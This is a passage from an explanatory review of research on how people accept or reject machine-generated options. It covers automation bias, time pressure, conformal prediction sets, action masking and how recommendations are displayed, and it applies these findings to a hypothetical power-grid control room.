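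People may take longer to decide when the stakes are higher and still accept a wrong option. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants with higher stakes deliberated longer than those with lower stakes, but tended to defer to wrong AI advice more often. The second result was only a trend, so it does not establish that high stakes make people worse at rejecting wrong advice. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to treat a long pause before "approve" as proof of careful checking.

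The form of the advice may matter too. In a 2001 study of pilots who ran into icing, one aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both helped when correct and harmed when wrong, but the one that recommended an action did more harm. However, when Manzey and colleagues tested three aids on 56 engineering students, they found about the same degree of automation bias whether the aid only diagnosed the fault, also recommended actions, or carried them out once the student agreed.

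### What time pressure does

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, tested the common belief that people rely on a machine when they are short of time. Participants, most of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had five minutes to match missiles on ships to planned missions, by hand or by asking the computer for a solution. In the low-pressure version, the task stayed the same throughout. In the high-pressure version, an order after three and a half minutes reversed the priorities of the missions, leaving participants 90 seconds to plan again.

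Sixteen people completed both versions. Under high pressure, the odds that they called on the automation more often were twice as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither their strategies, measured by three common sequences of actions on the screen, nor the quality of their plans changed significantly. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in either.

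Using the automation more was not a mistake here. The computer's solution always satisfied the fixed constraints, such as giving each mission a missile with the right warhead, although it was usually not the best possible plan. The top performer under high pressure asked for the computer's solution and changed one pair of assignments. Several others realised afterwards that they should have used the automation, but had felt too rushed to think of it. Some refused it because they didn't know the algorithm, and the researchers had the impression that the new order troubled these people most. The experiment therefore shows that people used automation more under pressure, but it doesn't show whether people under pressure accept more wrong options.

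*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far AI advice moved 28 participants' assessments in a pathology experiment, with and without time pressure. It used the weight of advice, which is 0 when a person ignores the advice and 1 when they adopt it fully. If someone first estimates 20, sees the AI suggest 40 and settles on 30, the weight is 0.5. The average weight rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). The increase is modest, and the averages include good advice as well as bad.

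Many researchers now assume that people rely more on AI when they have less time. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies for this effect and uses it to check a new measure of reliance on AI. Forty people built web applications with AI tools, half with a one-hour limit and half with a four-hour limit. A valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores.

The effect of time pressure also depends on when in the task it occurs. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), on AI in emergency medical services, cites studies in which people relied more on AI suggestions when they had little time to observe beforehand. They evaluated the advice better and followed it less blindly when they had enough time after receiving it. The grid operator needs two minutes for orientation before receiving the plans, followed by 45 seconds to read each one. Cutting the orientation to save time may therefore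 make the operator quicker to agree.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment that seems to show the opposite. Participants with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation. Both results can be true, because extra time can help a person notice either the machine's mistake or their own. An experimenter can't tell which has happened from acceptance rates alone, and has to count acceptance of correct and incorrect advice separately.

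### Rejecting a correct option

People also turn down good advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's recommendation in favour of one's own judgement, despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. It often begins when someone sees the machine make a mistake, so the experience that makes an operator check more carefully can also make them discard sound plans. *From 911 to Hospital* lists rejecting correct solutions among the possible effects of stress, along with delay and overreliance on rules of thumb.

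The best-known military case is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. The United States Navy's investigation gave a somewhat different account, in which the system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship.

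On either account, the machine had correct information and the people acted against it. But the case is a doubtful example of aversion, if aversion means distrust, because a crew member who expects an attack and misreads a climbing aircraft as descending has not decided that the computer is unreliable. That mistake is closer to looking without seeing, except that the person is misled by their own expectation instead of by wrong advice from the machine.

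Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested whether people reject a machine's advice even when it matches their own earlier solution. They recorded how air traffic controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft, and later showed each controller the same situation in disguise, with the controller's own solution presented as the computer's advice. The controllers rejected some of these solutions. A mismatch between the machine's methods and the controller's can't easily explain that. The controllers may have distrusted the machine, but they may also have solved the same traffic differently the second time. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to know how often controllers depart from their own solutions when nobody mentions a computer.

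### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same survey in 2022. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or under and had attended university.

Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most test rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was correct. The figures below are for AI advice in the five easier rounds, where every feature needed for the right answer was visible.

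| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which the person switched to a wrong AI answer | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds that the researchers classed as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The difference was still statistically significant in the third row's estimates, which adjust for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to it.

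The last row is harder to interpret. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine kinds of round included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly answers "friendly" and sees the AI agree has no reason to switch, yet would count as having rejected correct advice. If so, the figures of 44 and 45 per cent greatly overstate aversion and can't support the claim that it was more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that the measure does not separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

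The paper suggests that the cadets' training may explain why they followed wrong advice less often, but acknowledges that this is unproven. With two possible answers, 52 per cent correct in practice is barely better than guessing, and somebody who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Part of what looks like bias in the public may therefore also be a sensible response to a task they could not do. The adjustment for practice scores counts against this explanation, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

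The cadets were also volunteers. The course director invited 529 and offered bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total for completing the survey. Those who took part may be more conscientious than the rest. The surveys were three years apart, which gave the cadets more time to use chatbots and see them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that the average person's knowledge of AI had probably changed little, but they have no public sample from 2025 to confirm this.

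Two of their results bear on what kind of training could be responsible. The cadets scored higher than the public on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, but this index did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, which suggests that AI education is not the main cause. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds, against 4.6 when testing was still under way), while the public made almost no distinction. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible in general, but in this survey the adviser described that way was wrong as often as the other. Neither group responded significantly differently to AI and human advisers, so some of the effect may be deference to advice of any kind.

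Skitka's experiment with 144 students assigned training at random, which makes it a stronger test than the West Point survey. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no reliable effect (3.31). Training can reduce commission errors, at least shortly afterwards and in a laboratory. Learning about the errors did not reduce omissions, however, and the West Point survey did not measure omissions, so its result may not extend to them.

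## Choosing which options reach the person

An operator who has learned to check plans carefully still needs a good one on the screen. Coverage is how often the option set contains the right option. A program can raise coverage by showing more plans, but in the running example each plan takes 45 seconds to read and only eight fit into ten minutes. The program therefore has to cut four thousand candidates to about eight without losing the right one.

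### Discarding plans that cannot work

The easiest plans to discard are those that nobody could carry out, such as one that relies on a breaker under repair. Programs that learn to play games use a similar method called action masking. Before the program picks a move, a filter removes any that are irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe at that point in the game. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* that programmers can write such a filter by hand or train a model to do it.

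A filter does least harm when it enforces only facts and firm rules. Whether a plan overloads another line is a fact that a simulation can check. But a rule such as "no plan may cut off more than 5,000 customers" is a preference. It would discard a plan that cuts off 5,100 homes and spares a hospital, so the operator could not weigh the homes against the hospital. Preferences are safer in the ranking, where such a plan can still reach the screen if the others are worse.

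A filter that uses outdated data, such as an old map of the network, can discard good plans without the operator seeing which ones are missing. A short summary of why plans were discarded would help. For example, it might show that 3,100 plans would overload a line, 640 use breaker 14, which is listed as out of service, and 170 break a safety rule. An operator who knows that technicians repaired breaker 14 that morning can spot the mistake without opening any of the 640 plans.

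### Removing near-duplicates

A search program often finds many versions of the same good idea. Nine of the operator's twelve plans might shift current to the northern lines and differ only in the order of two steps or in a few megawatts of output. The list then contains four distinct choices, and if a northern breaker sticks, all nine may fail.

Suppose that shifting the current north is right in 60% of alarms like this one, shifting it south in 25%, and lowering the output of a power station in 10%. Ten northern plans take 450 seconds to read and can cover at most 60% of the alarms. One plan of each kind takes 135 seconds to read and can cover up to 95%, depending on whether each plan shown is a good version of its kind.

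A simple way to remove the duplicates is to keep the top-ranked plan, drop every plan that is too similar to it, and repeat with the remaining plans until none are left. The designer has to define "too similar", and it is usually better to compare the plans' results, such as which lines carry the current and which customers lose supply, than their steps. Plans with quite different steps may leave the network in the same state, and changing a single step may determine whether a hospital has power. Since any rule can hide a difference that matters, the program could keep the dropped plans one click away from the plan that represents them.

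### A threshold from past cases

Even after filtering and removing duplicates, thirty distinct plans may remain. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing how many of them to show. It uses past cases with known answers to set a threshold, so the option set contains the right answer at a rate the designer chooses.

Suppose the control room has records of 99 alarms that nobody used to build the program, and engineers have since agreed on the right plan for each. For every alarm, the program assigns each candidate plan a confidence between 0 and 1, and the confidences add up to 1. A plan's error score is 1 minus its confidence. The designer runs the program on the 99 alarms and records the right plan's error score for each. If the target is 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these scores.

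Say that this score is 0.85. From then on, the program shows every plan with an error score of 0.85 or less, which means a confidence of at least 0.15. The length of the list varies from one alarm to the next:

| Confidence in the candidate plans | Plans shown |
| --- | --- |
| 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 1 |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.17, 0.08 | 3 |
| 0.10 for each of ten plans | 0 |

The method is known to sometimes produce an empty list, as in the last row. In the image-labelling study *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), people could choose from all the labels whenever this happened. In a control room, an empty list would also be a warning to the operator that the program has no strong candidate.

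Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain why the threshold works. If a new alarm is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, and all 100 error scores are sorted from smallest to largest, the score of its right plan is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. The program shows the right plan if that score lands in one of the first 90 places, which has a 90% chance of happening. In general, the designer finds the threshold's place among the past scores by adding one to the number of past cases, multiplying by the target and rounding up. With 99 cases, the highest possible target is 99%, for which the threshold is the largest score. A target of 99.5% would require a hundredth past score, which doesn't exist, so the program would have to show every plan.

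The coverage stays at 90% even if the program's confidence is inaccurate. A poor program often gives the right plan low confidence, which raises the threshold and makes the lists longer.

The method requires the right plan to be among the candidates. If the program never generated the right plan for one of the 99 alarms, the designer should treat that alarm's error score as infinite. A 90% target can still be met with nine such alarms, but with ten, the 90th smallest score is infinite and no threshold can reach the target. A designer who drops these alarms from the records will get a threshold that looks sensible but gives coverage below 90%.

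### Why the guarantee holds only on average

Suppose 80 of every 100 alarms come in ordinary weather and 20 in storms. If the option set contains the right plan in 97% of the ordinary alarms and 62% of the storm alarms, the overall coverage is 0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 62 = 90%. The guarantee holds overall, but in storms the right plan is missing from the operator's screen in 38% of alarms.

Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly describe the method as measuring uncertainty for the individual case. No method can guarantee coverage for every case without assumptions about how the data arise. The 90% is also an average over the sets of past cases the designer might have collected. A particular set of 99 alarms may by luck give a threshold that is somewhat too strict or too loose, and halving the typical deviation takes about four times as many alarms.

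A designer can set a separate threshold for storms, which brings coverage during storms to 90% as well. But this requires enough past storms for which the right answer is known, and most control rooms will have few.

The guarantee also depends on the new alarm being of the same kind as the old ones. Technically, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the order of all of them, old and new, would not change their statistical pattern. A new power station or a change in electricity demand can break this condition without any sign on the screen.

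### Whether such sets help people choose

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested conformal sets in a randomised trial with preregistered main comparisons. People named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, picked the emotion in online comments, or decided what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. Each combination of task and help had 50 participants, for a total of 450. Participants could answer outside the set.

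The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of set, so both were designed to include the right answer equally often. In all three tasks, people shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three answers (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and were shortest when the model was confident. The advantage was largest when the conformal set contained a single answer. This supports varying the length of the list instead of always showing, say, eight plans.

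People with conformal sets were clearly faster only in the task about names, perhaps because reading a set takes effort. In two of the three tasks, the model alone was also more accurate than the people it was helping. In the task about emotions, it was right 67.2% of the time, while people with conformal sets averaged 59.1%. So the conformal sets' success against other lists does not establish that a person should be choosing at all. The participants were members of the public without special knowledge, and the trial does not show how experts would have done.

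### Keeping every action close to the best

Conformal prediction assumes that each case has a right answer that someone can establish later, but many decisions have no single right answer because several plans would do almost equally well. For these decisions, Straitouri and colleagues use a different rule. The program scores every action, rescales the scores so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0, and keeps each action that scores within a chosen margin of the best.

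The margin sets how much of the decision is left to the person. Suppose five plans score 1.00, 0.96, 0.91, 0.70 and 0. A margin of 0.1 keeps the first three, which all score at least 0.90, and a margin of 0.05 keeps the first two. A margin of 0 keeps only the best plan, so the machine in effect decides. A margin of 1 keeps all five, so the person chooses unaided.

Because the scores are rescaled, a designer who improves the filter has to choose the margin again. If a better filter removes the worst plan, the plan that scored 0.70 becomes the new 0, and the top three plans score 1.00, 0.87 and 0.70. The same margin of 0.1 now keeps only one plan, although the top three plans themselves have not changed.

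Straitouri and colleagues tested the rule in a computer game about a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire spreads at random, more easily into tiles with more trees. A fire that nobody puts out burns out after three turns. An AI trained on 150,000 games scored the burning tiles, and the game faded the tiles outside the action set and did not let the player click on them. The 1,600 participants played ten games each, across about 40 different margins.

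With the best margin, players did 29.65% better than players without help and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The measure is roughly the number of tiles that catch fire, so the first figure means they lost about 30% fewer tiles. The best margins were between about 0.08 and 0.12.

Most of the gain over unaided players came from the AI, which was already much better than they were. The 2.31% still suggests that people can improve on a stronger partner by choosing among its near-best options. The players had no private information, since the AI also had the full state of the game. But the gain is small, and the researchers appear to have picked the best margin from the same games in which they measured it. This tends to overstate the gain, because a margin can perform best partly by luck.

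They also offer a procedure for finding the margin without trying every value equally often. It splits the range from 0 to 1 in half, tests the middle of each half with real players, drops any part that does clearly worse, and splits the rest again. To make the search reliable, they add a small random amount to the scores of all actions except the best, so that a slight change in the margin cannot cause a sudden jump in results. Their example run was limited to 30,000 plays, which they could draw from games already recorded. A control room with one serious alarm a week would need a simulator to produce enough trials.

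### Whether the person may choose outside the set

In both the fire game and the image-labelling study, people had to choose from the set, so they could succeed only when it contained the right option. If the set contains the right option in 90% of cases and people pick it in 80% of those, they succeed in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases. A person who always picked the right option when it was there would succeed in 90%.

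Adding options to raise the coverage does not help if people make correspondingly more mistakes choosing among them. If a shorter list has a coverage of 80% and people pick correctly from it 90% of the time, they again succeed in 72% of cases.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people were more accurate when they were limited to the labels in a conformal set than when they could also choose "Other" and pick a label outside it. This held across the useful range of thresholds, even though an "Other" option is an obvious remedy for the ceiling. The experiment collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories such as "bear", "truck" and "oven". The classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time, and people without help were right 76.0% of the time.

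An exit can do harm. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with the same 90% coverage, and people get 720 right without an exit. With one, they might find the right answer in 30 of the 100 cases where the set lacks it. But if they also leave the set in 40 of the 720 cases they would have got right, and answer those wrongly, the total falls to 710. The exit helps only if people can tell when the set lacks the right answer, and people often get this kind of judgement wrong when deciding whether to trust a machine.

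Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain their result similarly. When "Other" was available, people succeeded when the set lacked the right label less often than they failed when the set contained it. That comparison does not isolate the effect of offering "Other", because the failures include people who picked a wrong label from the set and might have made the same mistake without that option.

In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants knew the coverage of their sets and could ignore them. The conformal sets for the emotion task had a coverage of about 92%, and people chose from the set 92% of the time. They chose outside the set about as often as it lacked the correct answer, but this is useful only if they did so when the correct answer was missing.

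The result may not hold in a control room. All the photographs came from one collection and had the same amount of distortion, so the threshold stayed valid throughout. In the first ice storm in twenty years, coverage might fall from 90% to 60%. An operator who can't choose an option outside the set could then succeed at most 60% of the time, while the screen would still show 90% coverage.

The machine may also have the wrong objective. In the fire game, the AI had trained to save as many tiles as possible, which was what the players wanted. If there were a village at one edge of the forest, an AI that only counts tiles might fade the burning tile next to it, and a player who wanted to protect the houses could not click on that tile. On the grid, a program that minimises the number of customers without power might leave out every plan that favours the hospital.

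Finally, the right answer for every photograph was one of the classifier's 16 labels. Real decisions can have answers that the generator never produces. An operator might telephone a steelworks and ask it to shut down a furnace for an hour, but a program that generates only switching plans will not have that option among its four thousand candidates, so no threshold or margin can put it on the screen.

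In defence of strict sets, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez note that people in many jobs already use systems that limit what they can do, such as aircraft that prevent the pilot from taking certain actions. But blocking a few dangerous actions leaves the rest open, which is closer to filtering than to offering a list of three. Straitouri and colleagues also write that their method would need extending to account for safety and fairness in high-stakes work. For the grid, a strict set makes most sense for frequent, familiar alarms on which the control room has tested it. The case for an exit is much stronger where conditions may be new or the operator has information that the program lacks.

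### What the set leaves the person to work out

Hullman and colleagues make the more basic objection that a conformal set doesn't tell people how to choose from it. In their example, a doctor examines photographs of skin conditions sent in by patients. Suppose the set contains psoriasis and melanoma. If the doctor knew that the chance of melanoma was 5%, they could weigh it against the cost of a referral. But the set is the same whether the chance is 5% or 50%.

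The doctor might make a diagnosis and then check whether it is in the set, or might consider only the diagnoses in the set. They might treat the two conditions as equally likely. A cautious doctor might choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, and refer the patient in case it is melanoma. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this cautious strategy is best for somebody who has only the set and wants to guard against the worst case. No single strategy is best for somebody who wants the best result on average. In one image-labelling study they discuss, people also seemed to consider labels that were missing from the set but resembled those in it.

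The designer could add confidence scores to the list, but the scores may be unreliable, and how to present them is a separate problem. Even without scores, the length of a conformal set gives the person some indication of how uncertain the model is, and the trial by Cresswell and colleagues suggests that people can use this information.

A harder problem arises when the person has information that the model lacks, such as what a patient says during a conversation. Organisations often keep a person in charge for this reason. The 90% figure, however, is based only on the model's information. If the grid operator knows that a crew is working beside a northern line, the chance that the set contains the right plan may be far below 90%, and the operator has no simple way to combine this knowledge with the figure.

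If the person has no extra information, however, Hullman and colleagues expect automation to produce the best decisions, although an organisation may keep a person for liability reasons. So a strict set fits best where the person has least to add. The fire game is only a partial exception, because the players added something without having more information than the AI, but only about 2%.

Hullman and colleagues also warn against expecting large gains. They report that conformal sets had their biggest advantage over fixed-length lists with scores on images unlike the model's training data, and even there accuracy was only 4 percentage points higher. They suggest that designers start from what matters to the decision, such as the cost of mistakes or the length of the list, and then get as much coverage as they can within those limits. On the grid, this would mean fixing the limit at eight plans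 and measuring the coverage that remains, because the 90% guarantee no longer holds once a conformal set of twelve is cut to eight.

### How many options are too many

Choice overload is the idea that people choose worse, or give up choosing, when they have too many options. The best-known evidence is Iyengar and Lepper's *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000), in which shoppers came across a tasting display of either 6 or 24 jams. About 30% of those who stopped at the smaller display later bought a jar, compared with 3% at the larger one.

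Later research has disputed the size of the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between experiments. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) argues that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the task is difficult and people are unsure what they want. All three conditions apply to a grid operator in a storm. But most of this research is about shoppers, who can leave without choosing, and it often measures purchases or satisfaction instead of whether the choice was right.

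The labelling experiments are closer to the operator's task. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that when the right label was in the set, people picked it more often from smaller sets, except on the easiest images. They tested sets of different sizes on the same images, so image difficulty can't explain this. When Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the sets in the emotion task from 2.49 to 2.77 answers on average, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. The difference is small, and they had not planned this comparison. People did about equally well on sets of a given size in both versions, so accuracy seems to have fallen because fewer sets had a single answer.

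*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) presents a theoretical model of when a longer list is worthwhile. In the model, a shopper describes what they want to an AI assistant and receives a list of products. Describing it more precisely takes effort, and so does searching a longer list. Variety in the list makes up for whatever the shopper left unsaid.

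The list of plans can grow very fast with the number of preferences the operator hasn't stated. Suppose the program doesn't know which district the operator most wants to protect, how far to lower a power station's output, or how much risk to accept on a neighbouring line. If each question has three possible answers, the program needs 27 plans to cover every combination, and reading them takes more than 20 minutes. Answering one question reduces the list to nine plans, which is still one too many for the ten-minute window, and answering two reduces it to three.

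The best balance depends on how the program uses the description. If it picks products at random, in proportion to how likely each is to be the shopper's favourite, then in the model the best policy is often for the shopper to give some description and search a list of several items. If the program can instead adjust how strongly it favours products that fit the description, the best policy for products with many features is to rely entirely on either description or search, whichever takes less effort.

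Dong and colleagues give the example of a product with 15 features, for which they say the ideal list has 15 items. Their formula, e raised to the power of 0.15 times the number of features, gives between nine and ten items, so their figure is best taken as a rough illustration. They have not tested the model on people, and it assumes that the shopper always finds the best item on the list.

The model also assumes that the effort of searching grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from eight items to sixteen adds no more effort than going from one to two. This may suit a shopper who skims. For an operator who reads every plan, going from eight to sixteen adds 360 seconds, compared with 45 for going from one to two, so the ideal list would be shorter than the model implies and a precise request would be worth more. The control room can also settle some questions before any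 alarm, such as which districts to protect first, so that answering them takes no time out of the ten minutes.

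## Deciding how the options are shown

The designer also has to decide how and when to show the few plans left after the program cuts its list. The same three plans could appear as a plain table, as a ranked list with the top one highlighted, or as one recommendation with the other two behind a button. The operator could see them at the moment of the alarm or only after looking at the network display for two minutes. Every version includes the right plan, but the operator may be more likely to choose it in some than in others.

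### One recommendation, several options or a warning

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of showing doctors one program's output. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors can raise it with fluid or with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but excess fluid can collect in the lungs.

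The program searches hospital records for the 100 patients most similar to the one being treated. It groups them by which of twelve treatments they received, each combining one of four choices about fluid with one of three about vasopressors. It then recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate for the next four hours.

In a test on the records of 6,928 other patients, the program's recommendations scored better overall than what the doctors had done, but not in some kinds of complex case, such as those of patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. The program was weakest in the cases where doctors most wanted help, and the researchers built their experiment from such cases.

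In one study, 228 critical care physicians in the United States each read four to six case descriptions based on real patients and chose among 14 to 16 treatments. One group saw a single treatment recommended by a program, a second saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid. Every physician also judged one case without advice. Five specialists who did not see the program's output had rated each treatment from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

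| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only significant difference was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid (p = 0.002). The single recommendation's nine-percentage-point lead over unaided decisions could be due to chance (p = 0.077). A supplementary analysis, which also counted near-best choices and adjusted for the quality of the advice, did find the single recommendation better than no advice (p = 0.008). The originally planned analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, gave the same pattern as the main one, but the difference between the single recommendation and the options to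 avoid was only just significant (p = 0.049).

A designer therefore can't conclude that recommending one treatment is better than letting physicians decide alone. But the researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to protect physicians from the program's mistakes, and the results give no evidence that it did.

### Adjusting poor advice

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose well far more often than they would have by always following it, so they must often have chosen a better treatment instead. To find out how, Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other. A neighbouring treatment matches the recommended one in either fluid or vasopressors and differs by one step in the other. If the program recommends neither, for example, one neighbour is no fluid with one vasopressor.

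In 8.0% of decisions, unaided physicians chose the treatment the program would have recommended. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose it in 26.8%. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good, so some physicians followed bad recommendations.

Their use of neighbouring treatments, however, depended on the quality of the advice. With good advice, they chose a neighbouring treatment in 21.3% of decisions, compared with 48.7% for unaided physicians. With poor advice, they chose one in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians. The increase with poor advice was not significant by itself (p = 0.09), but it differed significantly from the decrease with good advice (p < 0.001). When the advice was poor, neighbouring treatments were also optimal far more often than treatments further away.

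Physicians tended to keep the recommended fluid and change the vasopressor. One case described a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. The share of physicians who planned to give her a vasopressor only if fluid failed was 24 percentage points higher among those who saw the recommendation than among unaided physicians. The program's advice seems to have led some physicians to this plan, even though the program could not have recommended it, because none of its twelve treatments was conditional.

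The researchers suggest that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient. Seven physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One felt "like someone else was watching over me". Some physicians shown several options to consider were frustrated that the options conflicted, and 23 of those shown options to avoid said they would rather know what to do. But seven comments are weak evidence for the researchers' explanation, and the researchers added the analysis of neighbouring treatments after collecting the data.

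Physicians given two or three treatments to consider chose a listed treatment in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. When the program wrongly listed a good treatment as one to avoid, physicians chose the listed treatments in only 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% for unaided physicians.

Moving to a neighbouring treatment works only if the program's mistake is small. The best treatment was often next to a poor recommendation in these cases, but there were only six of them, so that may have been luck. If the program recommended more than a litre of fluid for a patient who needed a drug to remove fluid, a physician would have to move three steps across the grid.

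The case descriptions were also not urgent. Physicians took a median of 106 seconds on each, more than twice as long as the grid operator has for a plan. Most worked in academic hospitals, and 78% rated themselves as experts in treating sepsis. The specialists' ratings are also a substitute for the most important outcome, patient survival.

### Pilots who saw a poor route first

In an older experiment, a suggestion did more harm. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights heading into storms. Ten pilots used each of three versions of the planning program. With the first, pilots drew a route on a map and the program calculated its fuel use and arrival time. With the second, they could also ask for the shortest route within limits they set, such as no more than light turbulence.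 The third had both tools and displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened.

In one of the four cases, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the suggested route was poor. The program had treated the weather forecast as certain, and its route passed to the east, between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together. A western route was better. The eastern route was the choice of:

- one of the ten pilots who could only draw routes;
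- three of the ten who could also ask for one;
- four of the ten who saw the suggestion at the start.

Layton and colleagues report no significance test for these figures. By a standard exact test, a gap at least as wide as one in ten against four in ten would occur about 30% of the time if the version made no difference, so the figures alone are weak evidence. The record of what the pilots looked at and said as they worked is more useful.

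Nine of the ten pilots who saw the suggestion still worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five of those who only drew and three of those who could ask. Several worked out the western route and rejected it only because the program predicted moderate turbulence near the end. They then returned to the suggested route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One pilot who did this said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

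Another case suggests why drawing a route can help. Pilots who drew their own routes had to choose each leg separately, so they looked closely at the point where the route passed near the storm, and many considered that the storm might move. Six of the ten stayed farther from the storm than the program's route did. In the other two groups, 18 of 20 pilots accepted the program's route, most of them after viewing it on a map of the whole country. Both the program's route and the wider ones were reasonable in this case.

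Drawing also produced some inefficient routes. In a case where the northern route had tailwinds, four of the ten pilots who only drew went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the ten had never looked at the wind map. Of the 20 pilots who could use the program's search, 19 went north. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot drew a detour that needed 24% more fuel than the western route.

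Layton and colleagues suggest that the program should find the best route on each side of a storm and show the routes together, so that pilots have to compare them. They did not test this, and they warn that pilots may fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one. Similarly, the grid operator's program could show one good plan of each kind, which would also keep the list short.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

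The machine can also supply evidence without recommending anything. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, calls the usual design "recommend and defend", in which a program gives an answer and then explains it. The explanation generally covers how the program reached its answer, which may not help a person reach their own. Koon favours evaluative AI, an approach from the computer scientist Tim Miller. The person considers the options, and the program sets out the evidence for and against each one and the trade-offs between them.

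On the grid, an operator who leans towards shifting current north would ask the program about that plan. It might show that the plan cuts off nobody but leaves a neighbouring line at 97% of its limit. The program would assess any other plan the same way, including one the operator had thought of.

The icing experiment mentioned earlier partly tests this idea. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) assigned nine pilots to fly without an aid, nine with a status display, which gave the icing condition, and nine with a command display, which gave the action to take. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches. Wrong information did more harm when the aid recommended an action, and it was also particularly harmful when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable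 unless the aid can be assumed to be perfectly reliable.

A status display leaves the pilot to work out what the condition requires. While doing so, the pilot may notice that the reported ice does not fit the way the aircraft is flying. But a wrong status reading can still mislead the pilot, just as a program that argues for and against each plan from an outdated network map would mislead a grid operator.

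How a program presents evidence also affects how well people decide. *Pilot information requirements for improved in-flight icing decisions* describes a web experiment in which 230 pilots made routing decisions with different icing displays. They made better decisions with every graphical display than with the existing text.

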